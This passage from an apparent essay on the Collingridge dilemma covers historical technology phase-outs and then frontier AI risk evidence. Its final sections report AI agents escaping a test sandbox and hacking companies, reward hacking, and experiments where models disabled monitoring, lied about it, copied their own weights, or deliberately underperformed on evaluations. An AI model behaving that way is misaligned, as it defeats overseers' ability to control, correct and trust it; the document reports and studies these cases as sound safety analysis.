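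| Harder: harm depends on social response | Weak, because it depends on behaviour | Weak, because rules must reach users | None |
| Harder: loosely defined technology | Very weak | Weak, because rules miss their target | None |

A new technology can cause a familiar kind of harm. A new engine, for example, emits gases that chemists already understand, and Parson notes that even disruptive inventions involve the same chemical elements. In such cases, regulators usually start late and then catch up. Supporters of controls often lose the first dispute or two, but as the number of engines grows, it becomes harder to call the pollution trivial, and engineers meanwhile show that cleaner equipment works. Parson counts this as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse during the delay.

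Harm is harder to control when its mechanism is newly discovered, because the discovery threatens a product that people already use. Besides CFCs, Parson lists Los Angeles smog, pesticides that build up in animals, and acid rain. He expects the discovery of a new mechanism to be a better predictor of trouble than the arrival of a new technology.

Some harms depend mostly on how people respond to a technology. When cars use less fuel, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving. A regulator would have to control how much people drive as well as how efficient engines are. Loosely defined technologies are also hard to regulate because one name covers many activities, so a rule based on the name can catch harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. Parson's examples include nanotechnology, "fracking", genetically modified organisms and artificial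 intelligence.

Parson himself classifies reactor safety, recombinant DNA and CFCs. Coal and lead each belong in two rows. People knew that coal smoke was harmful, but chemists worked out the long-distance spread of acid rain only in the 1960s and 1970s. Coal's effect on the climate fits neither row well because, as Parson points out, scientists had known the basic mechanism for over a century. Lead was a familiar poison in 1925, when factory workers died of it. But Parson's category of new mechanisms includes substances known to be dangerous but thought benign in small amounts, which describes Kehoe's view of lead in the blood of ordinary Americans.

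None of the five belongs in the last two rows, but recombinant DNA arguably moved there when it left the laboratory. *Responsible innovation and the reshaping of existing technological trajectories* (Macnaghten, 2016) reports on field studies of genetically modified crops in Mexico, Brazil and India. India adopted a ten-year moratorium on such crops in 2013, but researchers found that many farmers in one district of Odisha already grew modified cotton and that native seed had become hard to get. The regulators assessed each crop's risks to health and the environment, while much of the public argument was about foreign companies, trust and who benefited. The NIH had controlled a few laboratories through their grants, but no Indian agency had comparable control over cotton farmers.

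Parson's scheme poorly predicts how quickly the technologies in the table were controlled. CFCs, from a harder type, went from warning to removal in 22 years, while coal and lead, which partly belong to an easier type, each took more than 70. But he claims only that ignorance does not obstruct control in the easier cases, and he warns that politics still may. The scheme is also limited because its easier types are those in which people managed a risk while keeping the technology. Germany managed the risk of reactor accidents quite well and still found its reactors expensive to give up.

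### Five explanations of a costly exit

Coal power was 142 years old when Britain ended it, more than twice the age of CFCs when richer countries stopped making them, yet by then it was fairly cheap to close. The remaining life of the equipment explains the cost of late control much better than the age of the technology does, and not only for coal stations. Cars built for leaded petrol wore out within a couple of decades, whereas Germany permanently closed eight reactors months after parliament had extended the operating lives of its fleet.

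Cantillon (2023) gives an economic reason why phase-outs that follow the life of equipment attract less opposition. She argues that their main advantage is removing old equipment without heavy charges on people who still depend on it. A tax charges those people straight away. Under the American phase-out order on unleaded petrol, for example, owners of old cars could go on buying leaded petrol for years.

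**Scale.** Size does not predict the price of removal in the table. Coal supplied 40 per cent of British electricity in 2012, nearly twice the share that reactors supplied in Germany in 2010, and Britain paid less to give it up. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) studies large technical systems, such as railways and power grids, which join equipment to companies, regulators and training. Such systems resist change once they mature, and the historian Thomas Hughes thought it took something as great as a war to disrupt them. The American electric tram is a counterexample, because the car displaced it even though few towns of more than 10,000 people lacked a tram system by the First World War.

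Late control was easier when the larger system could keep working without the part being removed. Refiners changed the fuel and left the car alone. Britain kept its grid while its coal output fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015, according to Sovacool and colleagues.

**Concentration of interests.** Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues reviewed 870 publications on phase-outs in *Phase-out* and found little evidence that a phase-out is politically easier when it affects only a few sectors. Several of those publications describe a single industry, such as nuclear power, fossil fuels or agrochemicals, delaying, weakening or derailing a phase-out. With CFCs, however, concentration made control easier, because governments could control a great many users by monitoring the few companies that made the gas.

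When only a few companies make a product, they are easier to inspect, but they can also organise against regulation more easily. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on whether the producers can profit from the replacement. DuPont could sell new refrigerants, and many British generators owned gas-fired power stations. The Ethyl company, however, relied on the additive as its main product, and it sued.

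A coalition can also split. American tobacco growers were a mainstay of the industry's lobbying until cigarette companies began buying more leaf abroad. In *The political economy of actively phasing out harmful industries*, McDowall (2022) cites a 1990s survey in which 73 per cent of growers said they would support higher cigarette taxes if the money helped them leave tobacco. Starting in 2004, the government ended its quota system and paid growers about $3 billion over the following decade.

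**Lack of substitutes.** All four of the removed technologies in the table had substitutes, so it cannot properly test whether lacking one makes late control harder. Comparisons within a case are more useful. Spray makers gave up CFCs years before refrigerator makers, who had no ready alternative. Koretsky and Stegmaier record in *Technologies in Decline*, a 2023 collection they edited with two colleagues, that leaded fuel for small aircraft is still on sale in many parts of the world. Some of those aircraft have engines that need very high octane, and a new aviation fuel must pass strict safety approval. But having a substitute is not enough to get a technology removed. Kettering's team had several alternatives to lead in 1921, and lead stayed for 75 years.

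When a technology is removed, the damage done by its replacement can be greater than all the other losses combined, as it was when German coal plants filled part of the gap left by closed reactors. Any plan to remove a technology therefore needs to estimate that damage, which Collingridge's formula for the cost of a mistake leaves out.

**Control of expertise** explains delay better than expense. Kehoe's laboratory dominated the study of lead for four decades, and the first national rule on lead took 48 years. Independent scientists could check the producers' claims about CFCs, and the first rule came within four years. But expert dominance does not explain the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out. The government had plenty of competing advice in 2011, including from a commission that judged the reactors fairly robust.

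How early a country bans a hazard probably depends more on the product and its politics than on how well the country is run. *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2021) compares the years in which countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the insecticide DDT and other hazards. Wealth was often a poor predictor of an early ban, and countries that banned one hazard early did not reliably ban others early. The United States fits this pattern, since it stopped making CFCs in the same year that it banned leaded petrol, after very different waits.

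Equipment life, a profitable replacement and a cleaner replacement together fit the four removals reasonably well. But three factors chosen after looking at four cases would usually fit those cases, so they need to be tested on a case outside the table.

### A phase-out that stalled

Governments supported Quebec's asbestos mines until 2012, though the mines should have been easy to close. By the 1980s only two towns depended on them, one of about 6,000 people and the other of about 25,000. Manufacturers in rich countries were giving up asbestos as regulations tightened, so substitutes existed.

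According to McDowall, the company that owned the largest asbestos mine knew of the danger by 1920 and hid it. Miners knew by 1949 at the latest that the dust was harming them, when they went on strike partly over their health. The strike became a landmark in the making of modern Quebec, and the town came to take pride in its willingness to accept the risk. Many miners refused respirators, and in 1997 four of them ran the Paris marathon to show that they were well. The owner went bankrupt in 1983, after lawsuits and falling sales, and the province took over the mine. A year later the federal and provincial governments, the companies and the miners' union founded an institute to defend asbestos in foreign markets. Ottawa hesitated to offend Quebec, which had a strong independence movement.

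Opinion in the province turned when campaigners showed what exported asbestos was doing to people in India. The provincial government withdrew its support in 2012, and mining stopped almost at once. The province began a $50 million programme to bring in other industries only after that, in the same year. Canada announced a national ban in 2016.

The case supports some of the explanations above. The owners controlled what the miners learned, partly because most of the medical literature was in English, which few people in the town read. Neither the miners nor the company had a replacement to sell. The mine's small scale did not make control easier, and neither did its age, since public money kept the worn-out business going. Collingridge's account of entrenchment leaves out the miners' attachment to their work and their place in the province's history. He wrote about fixed costs and interests,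 and neither was large enough here to explain nearly thirty years of public support for an unprofitable mine.

### Which cases get studied

Five cases are too few to separate five explanations, particularly when several of the factors change together. McDowall also cautions that many countries left coal largely because it had become unprofitable, so the low cost of Britain's phase-out in its last decade of coal may be due more to cheap gas than to policy.

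The choice of cases creates a further problem. Trencher and colleagues found that researchers heavily favour single cases and well-known targets, with lead, CFCs, nuclear power and coal among the most studied. About half of the 870 publications describe the policies involved, but they offer little evidence on which kinds work better. Few discuss political resistance in detail. In *From terminating to transforming* (2021), Rinscheid and colleagues add that policymakers and scholars tend to treat a phase-out as swapping one component for another, which makes it look simpler than it is. Koretsky and Stegmaier conclude that phase-outs hardly ever go as planned, and that reversals and surviving special uses are common.

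The table probably makes late control look easier than it usually is, because completed phase-outs leave treaties and statistics, while an abandoned one may leave only a withdrawn bill. All five cases also come from rich countries, which could pay for new refineries and power stations. Lead and nuclear power bias the table the other way, because Collingridge chose them as examples for the trouble they had caused. The table also cannot include technologies whose harm nobody has found yet, just as a similar list drawn up in 1970 would have left out CFCs.

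## Objections to the dilemma and attempts to restate it

The five cases support parts of Collingridge's argument and contradict others. Some critics object to how he framed the problem, and no collection of cases could settle that objection. They think he treated technology and society as separate things, or left out the people who have to live with the result.

### Is technology separate from society?

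Ron Johnston objected to the dilemma in 1984 in the journal *Social Studies of Science*. According to Genus and Stirling, he read Collingridge as an externalist, someone who imagines a technology developing by itself while society tries to steer it from outside.

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt say they think Collingridge looked at technology much as an engineer looks at a machine tool. She watches how it moves, works out what it will do next and adjusts it, without being part of it herself. Liebert and Schmidt also think Collingridge assumed that innovation runs in a straight line from science to the market, and that the science end is much easier to control.

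If the critics are right, it makes little sense to ask when society should step in, because people in firms, ministries and households have been shaping the technology all along. The history of the car in Britain fits their view, since motorists' associations, a Royal Commission and angry villagers all helped bring about the tarred roads that made faster cars practical.

Collingridge replied in the same journal in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find the reply somewhat defensive, but his case studies are a better defence. The hedging circle, for instance, involves planners, power stations and households, and cannot be separated into technology and society. The objection applies more to his vocabulary, particularly the word "control", than to his explanations.

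According to Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues (2018) in *Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment*, Johnston also complained that Collingridge neglected the politics of decisions and wrongly separated facts from values. The second complaint fits poorly with Collingridge's 1979 thesis, in which he argued that facts can count against a value. But he did hope that experts who disagreed might be reconciled by appealing to "background values" they shared, and people often dispute those values too.

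Asle Kiran added to the criticism in 2012 in an article on telecare, the remote care of patients at home. He advised writers on responsible innovation, a field that tries to bring public concerns into research while it is under way, not to adopt Collingridge's position. He thought the choice between acting early and acting late was too simple. Genus and Stirling connect his criticism with "midstream" work, in which people from several disciplines settle what a technology is for while it is still taking shape. Croy had earlier identified a similar middle period through a different argument.

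Midstream work helps most when the people involved can notice the technology's effects. A patient can tell a designer within a week that a camera in the bedroom is unwelcome. But the garage workers in Ohio could not have felt lead building up in their bodies, and refrigerator owners could not have noticed a change in the ozone layer.

### Judging purposes before anyone knows the effects

Liebert and Schmidt accept that it is hard to foresee what a new technology will do, but they think people can know something else early on. Their argument goes roughly like this:

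1. The dilemma assumes that knowledge about a technology means knowledge of its consequences, which arrive late.
2. Much research now has a practical purpose from the start, including work that would once have counted as pure science. They call this kind of research technoscience.
3. Scientists and funders have to settle these purposes when they set the agenda for a research programme, long before there is a product.
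4. People can therefore discuss at that point whether the purposes are good, and what the planned techniques could make possible, without predicting all the consequences.
5. Researchers are participants too, so they can change direction from within and need not wait for a legislature.

The argument is attractive because it moves the debate to the time when a technology is easiest to change. But it answers the problem of prediction only if knowing a technology's purpose helps us predict its harms.

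Judging the technology's purpose would have revealed almost nothing in two of the cases. Leaded petrol was meant to make engines more economical, and CFCs were meant to make refrigerators safer. A panel that judged those purposes in the 1920s would have approved of both. Both products did what their makers wanted, and the harm came from what happened to the lead and the gas afterwards.

The breeder reactor, by contrast, was meant to make plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, so anyone who knew its purpose knew about one of its main dangers. Knowing a technology's purpose is most useful for predicting harm when the harm comes from the technology working as intended.

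Purposes also change after people have approved them. A committee that had approved CFCs as refrigerants would have said nothing about hairspray.

An early debate about a technology's purposes could still help indirectly, because it prompts people to ask whether something else would serve those purposes. In a public discussion in 1921, people might have compared lead with the other cures for knocking that Kettering knew of, and asked why the company preferred a well-known poison.

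Liebert and Schmidt also want people to examine a technology's potentials, meaning what it could do, which is more useful than examining its purpose alone. Examining the potentials of CFCs could have shown that the gases persist, though not that they threaten ozone.

Liebert and Schmidt do not claim to have eliminated the dilemma. They think Collingridge's solution goes too far, and that if people took his criteria seriously they might stop developing new technologies altogether. That seems exaggerated, since he asked people to prefer options that are easy to correct, and many new technologies are easy to correct. His criteria would mainly rule out technologies that exist only in large, expensive versions.

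### When a technology changes the values that people judge it by

Monitoring can establish what a technology does, but people still have to judge whether the result is bad. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek, philosophers who worked at the University of Twente, argue in *Ethics from Within* (2019) that a technology can change the values people use to make that judgment. Early on, nobody knows how it will affect those values, and by the time people do know, the technology is harder to redirect. *An absurdist ethics of AI* treats this as an ethical variant of the Collingridge dilemma.

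Kudina and Verbeek call their approach technological mediation, because it concerns how technologies come between people and the world and influence what they perceive and value. Verbeek has used ultrasound scans as an example. A scan lets parents see a foetus as a patient in its own right, and they may have to make a decision about an abnormality that earlier parents could not have known about. This may change what people expect of a responsible parent.

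Kudina and Verbeek reject two other responses to the dilemma. Some ethicists write "technomoral scenarios", stories about how a technology and morality might change together, which Kudina and Verbeek consider too speculative to rely on. Others treat the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society and regulate it as the results come in. In Kudina and Verbeek's view, this approach, which is close to Collingridge's, means giving up on anticipating anything.

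Kudina and Verbeek tried a third approach on Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, a small display and an internet connection, which Google introduced in 2013. They examined how people in online discussions about the device expressed new meanings of privacy. They call this studying "morality in the making". Because people argue about a device as soon as they hear of it, a researcher can observe their values shifting before the device is common. They describe the result as a modest form of anticipation that starts from evidence.

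*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* retells the Google Glass case. Google promised to put people "back in control of your technology", by which it meant that wearers would control their own data. This did not help the people around them, who had no visual signal to tell them whether a wearer was filming. They became suspicious of wearers on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms, and some spoke of "the end of privacy as we know it". They still cared about privacy, but the old definition no longer covered what worried them, so they worked out several new ones. On this account, a value is a hypothesis that people carry over from earlier situations and revise when it no longer fits.

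The study used comments that people chose to post online, and few of those people can have worn the glasses, which Google stopped selling to the public in January 2015. The comments can show the range of meanings people gave to privacy, but not how common each one was. It is also possible that nobody's values changed and that people were applying an old value to a new device, since most would have objected to a hidden camera in a locker room in 2012.

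Better evidence of change would be people accepting something they used to reject. Meta released its Ray-Ban Stories, glasses with a built-in camera, in Australia in September 2021. According to *Exploring social perceptions of everyday smartglass use in Australia*, the major eyewear chains sold them, and the national privacy regulator took notice. People may have become more tolerant of cameras since 2013, or they may not have noticed these glasses, which look like ordinary sunglasses and have no display.

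The car raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 1908 Lord Willoughby thought 215 deaths in a year was a reason for Parliament to act. About 1,600 people a year now die on Britain's roads, and hardly anyone proposes giving up the car. The number of deaths cannot show whether people value lives on the road less than they did, or value them as much as ever and think the car is worth more.

Kudina and Verbeek's objection has little force in the cases of poisoning, since people did not come to accept lead in children's blood. It matters more for harms to privacy or social life, which depend on what people will put up with. Collingridge could accept much of the objection, because he too thought people could be wrong about their values, but he expected them to find this out by discovering facts. On Kudina and Verbeek's account, a value can shift without anyone discovering a mistake. Complaints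 might then fall every year because people's values had changed, and those monitoring the complaints might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away. A record of the early objections would at least let them compare later attitudes with earlier ones.

*An absurdist ethics of AI* applies the point to the five general principles that Floridi and Cowls proposed for AI. Someone still has to decide what a principle such as autonomy means in a particular use of AI, and the technology may already have influenced that person's judgement.

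### Who takes part in the decisions

Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge more than they read him. These writers usually quote the dilemma, and some also mention corrigibility, but they seldom mention the hedging circle or the dogmatism of experts, the parts of his work that deal with power. The European Union made responsible research and innovation a theme of Horizon 2020, its main research programme at the time. Genus and Stirling worry that under such programmes people discuss how to carry out an innovation that powerful interests have already chosen, not which one to choose. The organisers decide whom to invite, and the important commitments are made elsewhere.

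They criticise Collingridge himself for offering little guidance on bringing affected people into decisions, even though he analysed cases in which those people were missing. They admit that responsible innovation still struggles with the same problem.

Quebec's asbestos industry shows why it matters who counts as affected. The miners were affected, and their union defended asbestos. People in India who breathed the exported fibre were also affected, but they had no say in Quebec. A rule that gave only the mining towns a voice would have prolonged the harm, which might have ended sooner if the Indian workers had been included.

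Genus and Stirling suggest that people should judge innovation less by its predicted outcomes and more by qualities they can observe now, such as openness, inclusion and reversibility. They want decision makers to explore disagreement instead of manufacturing consensus, and conclude that democracy is the most responsible way to govern innovation. This is compatible with Collingridge's view that several groups should share power. But the qualities can conflict, as Genus and Stirling acknowledge. Germany's nuclear exit followed decades of public argument and had broad support in parliament, yet the early closures were expensive and practically irreversible.

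### Small steps and urgent change

Collingridge's advice to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which seem to need large changes soon. Genus and Stirling raise this objection and reply that small changes can add up to a transformation, much as a flock of starlings turns without a leader, but they admit that the tension remains.

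Small steps limit the harm from a new mistake. But if the existing arrangement is itself the mistake, they also lengthen t₂, the correction time in the formula for the cost of a mistake, and the error cost E continues for every extra year. An industry that cuts its emissions by 2 per cent a year needs 34 years to halve them, compared with less than seven at 10 per cent a year.

Frequent steps can avoid part of the problem, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. Small units can also help. A country can install millions of solar panels and switch to a better design the following year, whereas a large power station commits it for decades. Collingridge's rule concerns the size of each commitment, so people can still make many at once.

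The harder conflict arises when people must take the next step before they can see the results of the last one. Collingridge values steps because people learn something between one and the next. It will take decades to see from the Antarctic ozone hole whether the bans on CFCs were enough, so governments had to tighten them based on calculations and measurements of CFCs in the air. If they had waited for the ozone to respond before each new step, much more of the gas would have escaped.

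### A second dilemma about whose needs count

Ribeiro and colleagues propose a second dilemma, the dilemma of societal alignment, to complement Collingridge's. It concerns the difficulty of matching innovation to the needs of different groups of people. Even if people could foresee every effect of a technology and change it at no cost, they would still have to agree on what it should do.

| | Dilemma of control | Dilemma of societal alignment |
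|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Unexpected effects | Meeting the needs of different publics |
| Who produces the knowledge | Formal institutions | Scientists, businesses and many publics |
| How people govern | Central rules | Negotiation, often informal |
| Kind of problem | Technical and organisational | Political, cultural and ethical |

They illustrate the difference with the smart grid. An electricity company can charge less when power is plentiful, and households that shift their consumption to those times will save money. Some households cannot change their routines, and others cannot afford an electric car or a heat pump that would let them benefit. Engineers can easily predict that these households will miss out, but project planners tend to treat householders' habits as a barrier to the technology instead of studying them.

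Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that Collingridge asked whether "we" can get technology to do what "we" want without saying who "we" are. The criticism is fair, because motorists and villagers wanted different things in 1908. Their table is less fair to him, because it associates him with central, formal regulation. He took from Lindblom the idea that affected groups should keep adjusting to one another, and later argued that each group should have a veto. The two 2018 critiques therefore describe his views rather differently, and Genus and Stirling's account is closer to his books.

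The new problem may not be a dilemma. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that neither their problem nor Collingridge's is a choice between two bad options, and they use the word in its looser sense of a difficult problem. But Croy set out Collingridge's argument as a strict dilemma, and the new problem can be set out in a similar way. According to *Moral dilemmas of animal production systems*, experts sometimes say that they would like to involve future users early, but can tell them little about the product to help them imagine living with it. Some experts use this as a reason to leave users out. If users wait until the product exists, they can give detailed opinions, but the design is already hard to change. Participation therefore involves the same trade-off between knowledge and control.

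The paper on animal production rejects the experts' excuse, because users' lives and the development of a technology are entangled from the start. People often know a lot about the problem a technology is supposed to solve. Ribeiro and colleagues mention patients who devised therapies for their own chronic diseases, although such inventions rarely spread widely because the inventors lack the means and incentives to distribute them.

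### The pacing problem

People often confuse Collingridge's dilemma with the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. Larry Downes, who writes about the technology business, expressed the pacing problem in 2009 as a rule that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. He thought this was mostly good.

The two problems can occur separately. West Germany's licensing law was ahead of its reactors, yet the country still found nuclear power hard to give up. In 1930 even the fastest legislature could not have regulated CFCs to protect the ozone layer. By contrast, the lack of federal power over leaded petrol in 1925 was a gap in the law that Congress could have closed without new knowledge of lead.

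Law can also lag by staying too strict, as the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA did when they kept restricting experiments that experts already considered safe.

A faster legal procedure mostly shortens the time needed to correct a mistake. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments do this, and so can voluntary codes and official guidance, which governments can revise without a new statute. None of them makes the harm appear sooner or a power station cheaper to close. Parson's distinction between knowledge and control conditions helps here because the pacing problem concerns only one of the several things that control requires.

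Collingridge wanted people to try things whose failure they could tolerate. He thought nobody could show in advance that a decision was right, so demanding proof of safety would be as unreasonable as promising such proof. Some commentators attribute nearly the opposite recommendation to the dilemma. They describe it as the pacing problem with a hidden recommendation that regulators should block new technologies until their makers prove them safe.

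The idea of a race between technology and law is also open to Johnston's objection. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* describes the belief that technology comes first and policy follows as a stubborn notion that many theories of technological development have rejected. Laws often shape a technology from the beginning. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led American car makers to fit catalytic converters, and the Supreme Court's 1980 decision to allow patents on engineered organisms brought money into biotechnology.

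## Frontier AI: how much is known about its harms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly run as agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Unlike CFCs, they had critics before they existed, including the computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, who all worried that machines might escape human control. But they are harder to study than CFCs because they keep changing. A CFC molecule made in 1987 was identical to one made in 1930, while an AI model from late 2026 can do things that models from a year earlier could not.

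### The evidence dilemma

After the 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park, governments asked a large group of scientists to review what researchers know about general-purpose AI. The group's second full review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks.

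The early half of the evidence dilemma is close to Collingridge's prediction horn. The late half is about the damage that happens during the wait, whereas his control horn is about entrenchment. In the formula for the cost of a mistake, this damage is the error cost E multiplied by the discovery time t₁. A government could face it even if nobody had come to depend on AI.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) warned that early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, and that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt forward suddenly. The 2026 edition omits this warning from its statement of the dilemma and adds that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. It thus applies the idea of entrenchment to rules as well as technologies. The NIH's frozen recombinant DNA guidelines are an example of entrenched rules.

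The newer edition also says more about the causes. It cites gaps in scientific understanding and developers keeping much of the evidence to themselves, and says competition and slow institutions make both problems worse. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, where understanding is weakest.

Bengio mentioned two sorts of policy that might soften the dilemma. One sort triggers specific precautions when new evidence of a risk appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Howard and Aub had much the same disagreement in 1925 over who should have to prove what about leaded petrol.

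Later events made both editions partly out of date. The first was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared the next month, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, and Bengio added a note saying it had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so its judgement that current systems could not cause a loss of control came before the incidents of summer 2026.

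### Harms that people have observed

Criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and people use it to make sexual images of others without their consent. It also causes accidental harm, as when lawyers file briefs that cite cases the software invented. Bengio and colleagues consider such harms well documented but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. A regulator can therefore know how a voice-cloning scam works without knowing whether such scams are becoming more common.

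In 2026, AI agents caused harm that nobody had asked them to cause. That summer, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up*. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from Anthropic had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into companies.

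Accounts differ slightly on what the OpenAI agents were trying to do during an internal test of their hacking ability. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that they were trying to get the answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the incident, thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program operated. Either way, the attack resembles what researchers call reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score through a shortcut, without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Researchers had seen reward hacking in the laboratory for years, but never with a break-in of this size.

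A scientific panel of 40 experts, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, published a brief on the incident in September. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's two interpretations. The default interpretation is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards were not keeping up with what the agents could do. The more worrying one is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety instructions they have understood and conceal their actions.

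The incident fits both interpretations. If poor security explains everything, better security will fix the problem, but if the training is at fault, more capable agents may find ways around the better security too. Nobody can tell from a hacking test how often agents would behave like this in an ordinary office, where no one has asked them to attack anything.

### Measured but uncertain: help for laboratory novices

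Many experts fear that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Until recently, the evidence came mostly from written tests. Bengio describes experiments in which a model sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than human experts with internet access, and one company raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

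A good plan is of limited use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work. In a randomised trial published in early 2026, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI models help novices do this work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses. Some could use AI models, while the rest had only the internet.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
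|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole series of core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The percentages in the first row amount to four people and five people, too few to show a difference in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in the cell-growing task, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance alone about 6% of the time. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

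A developer can point out that AI did not help more people to finish, while a worried official can point to the 1.4 figure from the same study. The study had too few participants to settle the question, as did the 1925 study of leaded petrol, but the experts in 1925 knew that drivers would be using the same additive in 1930. The novices in the AI study used models from mid-2025, and no comparable result for 2026 models seems to have appeared.

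The trial also measures average help better than the danger people fear most. An attack needs only one person or group to succeed, possibly people with some training, so an official would care most about the few who finish. A trial of 153 people provides little evidence about them.

Effects on jobs are uncertain for a different reason. National totals can hide a loss that falls on a small group, much as the Ohio study found extra lead in garage workers but not in drivers. Bengio and colleagues cite studies of Denmark and the United States that found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. Other studies found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one freelance website had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent.

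### Forecast only: loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The United Nations panel defines the term more loosely, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Hugging Face break-in arguably met the panel's definition while it lasted, but not the stricter one, because people stopped the agents. Some of the disagreement about whether loss of control has begun is therefore about what the term means.

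Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired both editions of the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, said humanity is "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The panel's brief is more cautious. It does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in charge.

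For a severe loss of control to happen, an AI system would have to be able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and be in a setting that gives it the chance. Bengio says all three conditions came together in the summer of 2026. Before then, most of the evidence on the first two came from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some switched off a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In another, a model copied files to a new server after being told they were its own code and weights. Bengio and colleagues say models that behaved like this usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

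A simpler experiment shows how a system can end up with a goal that nobody gave it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had done perfectly in training, so the researchers could not have seen from its training scores that it had learned the wrong goal.

Nobody has data on how often a severe loss of control over AI happens, because it has not happened. The existing figures are opinions, and they vary with the person and the wording of the question. In late 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question was about AI advances in general and 10 per cent when it was about people being unable to control AI. The second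 danger is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but separate groups answered the two questions, so no single researcher necessarily gave contradictory answers.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. These estimates predate the 2026 incidents.

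Parson discussed a similar disagreement in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Before physicists switched on two new particle accelerators, a few experts asked whether the collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, while others thought this impossible. Parson observed that whether people call such a risk very improbable or unknowable depends largely on how Bayesian they are. Collingridge would have called it unknowable. But this is not ignorance in his strict sense, since experts here have identified the outcome and disagree about its probability. His strict sense may apply to other harms from AI that nobody has identified yet.

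### Why measurement falls behind

METR measures AI models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it said that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and the strongest model it had tested was already at about that level. The measure is therefore unreliable for the most capable models, which are also the most worrying.

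Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task AI agents can manage has doubled every seven months since 2019. The novice trial began in June 2025 and its results came out about eight months later, by which time the length would have more than doubled at that rate. Careful studies of people take months, and more careful ones usually take longer.

Models now also often recognise when they are being tested. In its written reasoning during one evaluation, o3 raised the possibility of deliberately doing badly so that the company would release it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when they were told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Test results can therefore understate what a model is able to do.

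Even a genuine test score may not predict how a model behaves with the public. When researchers adjusted models to sound warmer, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

The companies that sell frontier models hold much of the evidence about the harms. They know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how it did in their own tests, but they publish only some of this. Their internal models can be more capable than anything outsiders can use. Outsiders cannot afford to build their own for comparison, since developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

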